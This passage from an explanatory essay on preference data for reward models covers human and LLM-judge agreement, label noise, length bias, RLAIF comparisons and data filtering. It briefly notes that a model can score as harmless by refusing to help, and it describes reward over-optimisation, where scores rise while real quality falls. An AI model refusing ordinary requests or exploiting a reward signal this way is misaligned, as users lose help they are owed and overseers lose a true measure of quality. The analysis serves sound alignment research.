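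Changing the raters can lower agreement too. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), lay users agreed with a model judge 80 percent of the time on answers about dietetics and mental health, while experts in those fields agreed significantly less often. When the researchers prompted the judge to act as an expert, it agreed with the experts more often, but its agreement with lay users fell to 76 percent.

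A prompt could also be hard even when agreement is high. A lay user may be unable to tell whether dietary advice is sound, and may choose the clearer or more confident answer. If the judge also favours clarity and confidence, the two will agree most of the time. The lower agreement with experts would then be the better sign of difficulty, although the experts may have disagreed with the judge for other reasons, including different professional opinions.

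### Do people and models struggle with the same items?

If low agreement came from difficult items, we might expect people and models to disagree on many of the same ones. Nakamura and colleagues found some evidence for this. On texts that divided the students, the models agreed less with people and much less with one another. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or in the labelling instructions.

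*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports something similar for court opinions. Models and annotators could choose between two directions or answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" and the annotator picked a direction. The models were uncertain about the same aspects of the texts as the annotators were.

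Studies of chat answers have found much less overlap. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, with two students on each pair. They called a pair ambiguous if its two labels were at least three steps apart on a five-step scale, and applied the same rule to labels from pairs of language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between people's ambiguous pairs and the models' was below 0.07. The correlation between people's disagreement and the models' was about 0.1.

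The same students also rated each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The overlap between the items that were ambiguous in each format was only 0.25, and the correlation was 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends more on the task format and the choice of labellers than on the item.

That conclusion goes further than two labels per pair can support. In case B, half the pairs are coin flips for everyone, so all labellers find exactly the same pairs difficult. Now suppose two people vote on each pair and two models do too. The chance of disagreement is 0.1 on the easier pairs and 0.5 on the coin flips, which gives a covariance of 0.04 between the people's disagreement and the models'. The variance of each is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so the correlation is

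0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19

Even perfectly shared difficulty would produce a correlation of only 0.19, because two people often agree by luck on a pair where each person's choice is a coin flip. The correlation with the models is lower, at 0.1, but a good deal of the difficulty could still be shared.

The overlap scores have a similar problem. Ambiguous items made up only 13 percent of the preference labels and about 10 percent of the separate ratings. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would have an overlap of about 0.11, so 0.25 is more than twice the chance level. The models in this study were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

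Other researchers used more votes or a better measure of difficulty and still found only weak links. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a test on 961 MT-Bench items with several human votes each. Human disagreement correlated weakly with the LLM judges' uncertainty, and not at all when Llama-3.1-8B compared the answers directly. On HelpSteer2, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

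*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) comes closest to measuring difficulty itself. The researchers fitted a statistical model to ratings of summaries, accounting for each summary's quality, each rater's severity, how strictly raters scored each criterion, and how they used the scale. They treated what remained as the difficulty of judging the item. Language models and people agreed moderately about which summaries were better, but the difficulty estimated for language models was only weakly correlated with that for people.

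A model's disagreement with people, or its own uncertainty, is a poor guide to which chat prompts people find hard. The evidence that the same items are hard for both comes from classifying political and legal texts, where the wording of a category can make labelling difficult for people and models. In chat, people and models may be uncertain for different reasons.

### How to test whether a prompt is hard

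The definition of a hard prompt suggests the most direct test, which is to collect several pairs of answers to each prompt, with gaps of different sizes. One way to analyse the votes is to add a factor k for each prompt to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r_A − r_B)))

A low k means that raters respond only weakly to differences in quality. Suppose response A scores 2 points higher than response B. Raters choose A 88 percent of the time if k is 1, but only 62 percent of the time if k is 0.25. They would also choose A 62 percent of the time if k were 1 and the gap in scores were 0.5, so we can't tell from votes on a single pair whether the prompt is hard or the two responses are close in quality.

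More pairs help only if the researchers know the gaps between the answers' scores from a source other than the votes. If they estimate the scores from the same votes, they can double every gap, halve k and fit the data just as well. The scores also shouldn't come from the judge under test, as they did in the persuasion study. A safer method is to damage a good answer deliberately, as Bamberger and colleagues did for their attention checks, or to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, as in JudgeBench. If raters still split evenly on such a pair, the reason can't be that the two answers are close in quality.

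An underspecified prompt can also have a low k, because people who want different things may disagree even about answers that are far apart. Repeated votes from the same person help separate settled preferences from guesses. Four or more votes from different people would also show whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few prompts.

Repeated votes from a model are much less useful. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), model judges that compared two answers consistently favoured one position on questions where people had no consensus. Judges that scored one answer at a time came closer to the spread of human opinion. Asking a model how hard an item is to judge may not work either. Dsouza and Kovatchev had four small models rate this difficulty and found no correlation between the ratings and human disagreement.

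If a prompt is hard because most people lack the knowledge to judge it, experts should agree with each other more often than lay raters do. Experts' agreement with GPT-4 is less informative, because it will fall if GPT-4 makes the same mistakes as lay raters. If experts still disagree with each other, the prompt may be hard even for them, or they may belong to different schools of thought, as with the clinicians who rated mental health advice.

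For prompts with a correct answer, researchers can show a reference solution to a random half of the raters. If agreement is higher in that half, the other raters probably had trouble checking the answers. If it isn't, the two responses may be close in quality or the raters may want different things. Zheng and colleagues showed reference solutions for some questions but did not vary who saw them, so their data can't be used to measure how much the solutions helped. The solution should come from a checked answer key, because a wrong one could raise agreement by leading the raters who see it to the same mistake.

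Researchers who sort prompts by how much people disagreed also need to use one set of votes for sorting and another for measuring agreement. He et al. hold out each human rater in turn and treat that person as the model, which shows how large a gap the sorting creates by itself. Without this check, any labeller can appear to do well on the disputed items.

Recording which questions raters skip could provide another measure of difficulty with little extra work, because it would show where raters thought they couldn't judge. This measure would miss prompts that raters wrongly thought were easy, so it works best alongside a test with known answers.

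## How much does disagreement matter to the model trained on the labels?

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so a single wrong one does little harm. Many wrong labels can do a lot of harm or almost none, depending on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the reward model can learn.

### Random mistakes

Suppose labellers flip a share e of their labels at random. If they would otherwise choose answer A with probability P, they now choose it with probability

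e + (1 − 2e)P

With e at 25 percent, a preference of 80 percent becomes 65 percent. A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split has halved, from 30 points to 15, and the number of labels it takes to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. The developer therefore needs roughly four times as many labels. (The factor is 4 for close pairs and nearly 6 for this one, because votes that split 65–35 also vary more than votes that split 80–20.)

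The flips also shrink the gaps between scores. No response can now win more than 75 percent of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry formula no gap can exceed log 3, about 1.1. The gap for the 80 percent pair falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

A developer who knows e can undo the compression. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula used in a method called robust DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

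With e at 25 percent, this is 1.5 times the first loss minus 0.5 times the second. Averaged over many labels, it equals the loss that clean labels would give. But the developer still needs the extra labels, and the formula assumes that e is the same for every pair. According to the guide, most real noise is between 5 and 20 percent, a little below the 26 percent error rate implied for AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers.

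If the number of labels is fixed, noisier labels make the reward model less accurate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of its training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. Accuracy was 84.3 percent with clean labels, 80.4 percent with a quarter of them randomised and 75.7 percent with half. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so randomising half of the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong.

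Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, then trained two small reward models. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the two answers' scores shrank much faster, halving at 16 percent swapped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. Wu treats this as damage that doesn't show up in accuracy, but some of it is only the compression that the formula predicts. For a pair at 80 percent, the gap should halve when e is about 22 percent, without changing the order of the answers.

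Noise did seem to affect what the reward models measured. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of the labels swapped. Swapping half removes all information about people's preferences, including any for length, so the correlation must come from the network or the training process. A reward model trained on very noisy labels may therefore give longer answers higher scores even if no labeller preferred them.

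Large errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to Wu, somebody found a scoring bug in UltraFeedback only months after its release, by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Now suppose that labellers act as if the longer answer deserved an extra 0.5 points, and never click at random. If the shorter answer is really better by 0.3, the longer one leads by 0.2 and gets 55 percent of the labels. The majority is then wrong 69 percent of the time with 25 labels and 99.9 percent of the time with 1,001, so more data makes the reward model more likely to rank the two answers wrongly. The chat model then learns to write longer answers, because extra length raises its score on every prompt.

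Robust DPO can't correct this, because it assumes that every label was equally likely to be flipped, while these labellers make mistakes only when the worse answer is longer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports tests in which the chance of a flip depended on the example. Standard DPO's performance fell quickly as flips became more common, while the performance of a version that estimated each example's chance of a flip declined less.

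*Beyond Binary Preferences* also covers "systematic" errors and reports almost no harm from them. But those errors were in how the ratings were calibrated, so the result is little evidence of whether a labeller's preference for a feature such as length would do harm.

### Are people noisier and models more biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than model labels but less biased. *Synthetic Data*, Manning's preview of the chapter, adds that AI feedback is easier to start with but "prone to systematic second-order effects".

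AlpacaFarm's figures support the part of the rule about noise, since GPT-4's labels varied far less than the crowdworkers' (0.1 against 0.35). GPT-4 also disagreed with the majority of four crowdworkers 33 percent of the time, which is harder to interpret. Dubois and colleagues treat this disagreement as bias, which is zero for the crowdworkers by definition.

A majority vote of four crowdworkers is still noisy. If each one is right 74 percent of the time, as their agreement rate implies, and their mistakes are independent, a second panel of four would disagree with the first on about 28 percent of pairs. GPT-4's disagreement rate was only about 5 percentage points higher.

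The crowdworkers and the simulated labellers also had similar preferences. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62 percent of the time and simulated labellers 64 percent. For answers that contained a list, the figures were 69 and 63 percent. When Dubois and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, the chosen answers averaged 565 characters with human labels and 570 with simulated ones. Some of the longer answers were probably better, so these figures don't measure bias alone, but using human labels clearly did nothing to prevent longer answers.

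The rule works better as advice about collecting repeat votes, since extra votes on a pair usually improve a human label more than they improve a GPT-4 label.

A mistake that GPT-4 repeats each time it labels the same pair can still average out over many pairs. If it misreads a question about chemistry and then, for an unrelated reason, a question about cooking, the two errors act as noise because they share no pattern for the reward model to learn. GPT-4's mistakes act as bias only when they correlate with something the reward model can detect, such as length, headings or a confident tone. A developer therefore can't tell from low variance on repeated questions how much bias the trained model will learn.

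### Google's comparison of AI and human labels

The most direct test is to train one model on each kind of label and ask people which model's output they prefer. Lee and colleagues did this with PaLM 2. They started from pairs that people had already labelled: 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and two sets of more than 40,000 dialogues from Anthropic, one labelled for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They had the largest PaLM 2 label the pairs again. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and one on PaLM 2's, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2. Three people ranked each set of summaries or helpful replies, with no ties allowed.

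| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2's agreement with the human labels | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model trained on PaLM 2's labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Human-label model preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% | Not measured |
| AI-label model preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% | Not measured |
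| AI-label model preferred to the human-label model | 50% | 52% | Not measured |

PaLM 2 disagreed with the human labels on 22 to 31 percent of pairs, yet people liked the models trained on its labels as much as those trained on human labels. On harmlessness, evaluators judged 64 percent of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for the model trained on human labels and 88 percent for the one trained on AI labels. A model can score well on this measure by refusing to help, and the evaluators didn't rate how useful the replies were.

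The 78 percent agreement on summaries is probably too high for the dataset as a whole, because the researchers measured it only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident. That leaves out many close pairs. The researchers used all of the pairs to train the reward models.

The equal results have two likely explanations. Most of PaLM 2's disagreements with people may have been random and so averaged out, or the human labellers, PaLM 2 and the evaluators may all have had the same biases. A preference for longer summaries was one possible shared bias. After a correction for the trained models' longer summaries, the AI-label model's win rate against the starting model fell from 71 to 59 percent and the human-label model's from 73 to 61 percent. Much of the apparent improvement in summaries was therefore associated with length, but the two models still performed about equally well.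 When they were compared directly, the AI-label model's length-corrected win rate against the human-label model was 47 percent on summaries and 50 percent on helpfulness.

Other results from the study suggest that a labeller's agreement rate is a poor guide to how good a model trained on its labels will be. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels on only 62.7 percent of the summary pairs, yet people preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68 percent of the time. After the length correction, the figure was 59 percent, the same as with the large labeller. When the order of the summaries was swapped, the small labeller favoured the same position both times on 56 percent of pairs, nearly always the second. Lee and colleagues averaged the labels from the two orders, which probably turned many of these into near-ties that did little harm.

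In another test, the researchers changed only the labelling prompt, which raised the agreement rate from 76.1 to 78.0 percent. People preferred summaries from the model trained with the new labels 59 percent of the time, but its reward model was less accurate on held-out human labels, at 74.2 percent against 77.9 percent for the first model's. With only two models to compare, the better labels may explain little of that preference.

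Adding PaLM 2's labels to the human ones didn't help either. The model trained on both won 48 percent of direct comparisons with the model trained on human labels alone, which is not a significant difference.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to be careful with claims that AI labels improved a model. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they use preference labels. In many open projects, GPT-3.5 wrote these examples and the stronger GPT-4 supplied the labels. GPT-4's labels raised the win rate of most such models by more than 10 points. But when GPT-4 wrote the example answers, models trained without the labels did as well or better. The improvement had come largely from the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the models' answers in these tests, which should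 have favoured the models trained on its labels.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) report similar evidence from training simulated bodies to stand, walk and run. They found that synthetic and human labels could produce similar performance without agreeing closely, and that training only on examples with high agreement between people brought no meaningful gain. Their synthetic labeller wasn't a language model, so this is only loosely relevant to GPT-4.

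### Why AlpacaFarm added noise to its labels

Dubois and colleagues found a difference that Google's comparison of finished models wouldn't show. They trained separate reward models on labels from crowdworkers, from the pool of 13 simulated labellers with a quarter of the labels flipped, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. They optimised harder and harder against each reward model, either by running PPO for more steps or by picking the best of more answers, up to 1,024 per prompt.

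With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising, which is called over-optimisation. The noisy simulated labels produced the same rise and fall, but with the single GPT-4 prompt the win rate never fell. A developer who relied on the single-prompt result would have optimised for too long. They would also have concluded that picking the best of 1,024 answers was much better than PPO. But with human labels and human judges, PPO won 55 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model and best-of-1,024 won 51 percent.

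Noise causes over-optimisation because a reward model's score is partly real quality and partly error. The answer that scores highest out of 1,024 is probably one the reward model overrates. In a simple bell-curve model where errors vary as much as quality does, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. The win rate falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers, which can happen when training pushes the chat model towards unusual text.

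The researchers tested this by changing one factor at a time. GPT-4's labels produced over-optimisation once the researchers randomly flipped some of them, while the varied pool without flips did not. They tried flipping 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of the labels, and 25 percent was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation.

GPT-4's labels probably looked safer than they were, because the same GPT-4 prompt also judged the trained models. A reward model can imitate such a consistent labeller closely, and if both share a bias, the judge will keep rewarding it. For a fairer test, the researchers had people judge the models:

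| Labels used for training with PPO | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated pool with a quarter of labels flipped | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

GPT-4's labels helped, but human labels helped more, even though they were much noisier. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these win rates imply that people would choose the GPT-4-label model over the human-label model about 45 percent of the time, a little below Google's 50 and 52 percent. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 5-point gap between them could just about be due to chance. The crowdworkers who judged the models also came from the same small group that supplied the labels, so the human-label model could have learned their particular tastes.

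Training on the noisy pool's labels worked no better than not training. Noise probably explains most of the difference from the single GPT-4 prompt, but the pool also included models weaker than GPT-4. 10,000 pairs were too few for the random errors to average out.

### Does it help to drop the difficult pairs?

Developers often remove the pairs that labellers disagree on. Several experiments show large gains from this, but their definitions of a difficult pair differ.

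Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on all of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless pairs and used it to measure the gap between the two answers in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4 compared each trained chat model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data.

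| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest gaps | Share of pairs kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, so the gains look somewhat larger than a developer should expect. A bigger concern is that GPT-4 was the judge. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 label 512 of the training pairs 12 times each, it matched the human label on 83 percent of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps and on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Dropping the small-gap pairs therefore removed many labels that GPT-4 disagreed with, and some of the improvement may be a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

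The theory behind the method doesn't depend on GPT-4. A hard label gives a pair that people would split 55–45 the same target as one they would split 99–1. Dropping the closely split pairs reduces the resulting error, and so would recording the 55–45 split.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a preference pair's difficulty by how badly a model predicts its label after training on other pairs. Training with DPO on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave win rates 9 to 16 percent higher than standard DPO on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark. Models from 2 to 9 billion parameters learned the examples in much the same order, so the difficulty wasn't specific to one training run.

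The researchers argue that these examples are too advanced for the models, rather than mislabelled. As evidence, they flipped the labels of the most difficult 40 percent of a smaller dataset and found that this didn't prevent the loss of performance. But flipping a whole group of labels only helps if more than half of them are wrong. If 30 percent were wrong, flipping would make 70 percent wrong, and if the labels were random, flipping would change nothing. The test therefore rules out that most of the labels are wrong, but many still could be. A label can also be difficult to predict because the answers are close in quality, the prompt is hard, or the labeller had unusual taste.

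Their evidence on model size is more persuasive. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model. If the difficult pairs were only noise, the larger model should not have benefited from them more than the smaller one.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite, training on the pairs whose two answers a DPO-trained model distinguishes least. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) points out that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores less than one point apart, so filtering by score gap can discard much of the data. Its method applies DPO to the easy pairs and trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in the difficult ones. Imitation makes sense if both answers are good and the label only picks between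 them.

The Bradley-Terry formula also gives a reason to keep close pairs. The information a label adds about the gap is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.05 for a 95–5 pair. A label on the even pair is therefore about five times as informative, if mistakes are no more common there. Wu tested the effect of mistakes by reversing all the labels in a group of pairs. Reversing the 30 percent with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to tell answers apart, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps did much less damage. Reversing a whole group is a systematic error, so the test exaggerates the damage careless raters would do by mislabelling close pairs, but it is still surprising that the clearest pairs mattered so little.

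The conflicting advice makes more sense once we separate two kinds of gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, compared the gap according to an outside reward model with the gap according to the chat model in training. A small outside gap means that the answers are close. A small gap in the chat model means that it hasn't yet learned the difference. They selected pairs by

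outside gap − the chat model's own gap

so that the best pairs have a clear winner that the chat model doesn't yet recognise. Training on the top 40 percent of pairs by this measure beat a random 40 percent by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, another automatic benchmark. Selecting on either gap alone also helped, but less.

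The measure compares how strongly the two models prefer an answer, but not which answer they prefer. In one example, the outside reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 points and the chat model favoured the right one by 5.5. The pair's score is the difference, only 0.7, so it gets a low priority, which keeps a bad label out of training. A pair on which the chat model is confidently wrong would get a low priority too.

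### Relabelling, soft labels and minority views

A developer could also keep the disputed pairs and collect more labels, but this is expensive if the aim is to learn how people are split. Lin and colleagues calculate that an evenly split pair needs 97 labels to estimate the split to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Collecting 97 labels for each of AlpacaFarm's 10,000 training pairs would cost about $290,000 at the crowdworkers' rate, compared with $3,000 for one label each.

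If labelling mistakes are random, labelling new pairs usually helps the reward model more than relabelling old ones. A label with error rate e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean label. If a quarter of labels are wrong, each is worth about 0.25, so single labels on three new pairs are worth about 0.75 in total. The majority of three votes on one pair is wrong 16 percent of the time and is worth only about 0.47. Keeping all three votes avoids this loss, but the reward model is still trained on one prompt instead of three.

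Asking raters to explain their choices isn't a reliable way to find mistakes. In a separate experiment, Wu had 50 people compare answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the switch only 9 percent of the time, and many praised the answer they had rejected.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model disagrees with a noticeable share of the labels for most kinds of task in open preference datasets, and recommends filtering the data by that model's scores. Filtering can remove mistakes, but it also removes human preferences that the reward model doesn't share.

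Soft labels keep a record of the split, but the trained model may still ignore the minority. Take the earlier example in which 60 percent of people prefer a short answer and 40 percent a long one. If a developer trains on a soft label of 0.6 with DPO's constant multiplier, β, at 0.1, the value that Dubois and colleagues used, training should in theory multiply the odds of the short answer by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58

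If the model was equally likely to write either answer before training, it would now write the short one 98 percent of the time. The label was accurate, but the 40 percent of users who prefer the other answer would almost never get it. To serve both groups, the developer has to tell the model which kind of user it is answering, or train it to ask.

Dropping disputed pairs distorts the split even before training. If three people label each pair with a 60–40 preference for the short answer and the developer keeps only unanimous votes, 28 percent of the pairs survive, and 77 percent of those favour the short answer. Such prompts also become scarcer relative to those with clearer preferences, since 73 percent of pairs with a 90–10 preference would survive. Lin and colleagues saw signs of a related problem. Performance fell when they kept too little of the data, and they suggest that the reward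 model had learned a simplified version of what people prefer.

A filter based on GPT-4's consistency does not remove GPT-4's biases, because it keeps any label that GPT-4 gets wrong in both orders of the responses, as GPT-4 often did on LLMBar.

When a hard prompt has a known answer, the developer can take the label from the answer key instead of dropping the pair or counting votes. These pairs may be some of the most useful for a capable model. If the result from Gao and colleagues extends to larger models, a filter tuned on a small model will discard pairs that a larger one could have learned from.
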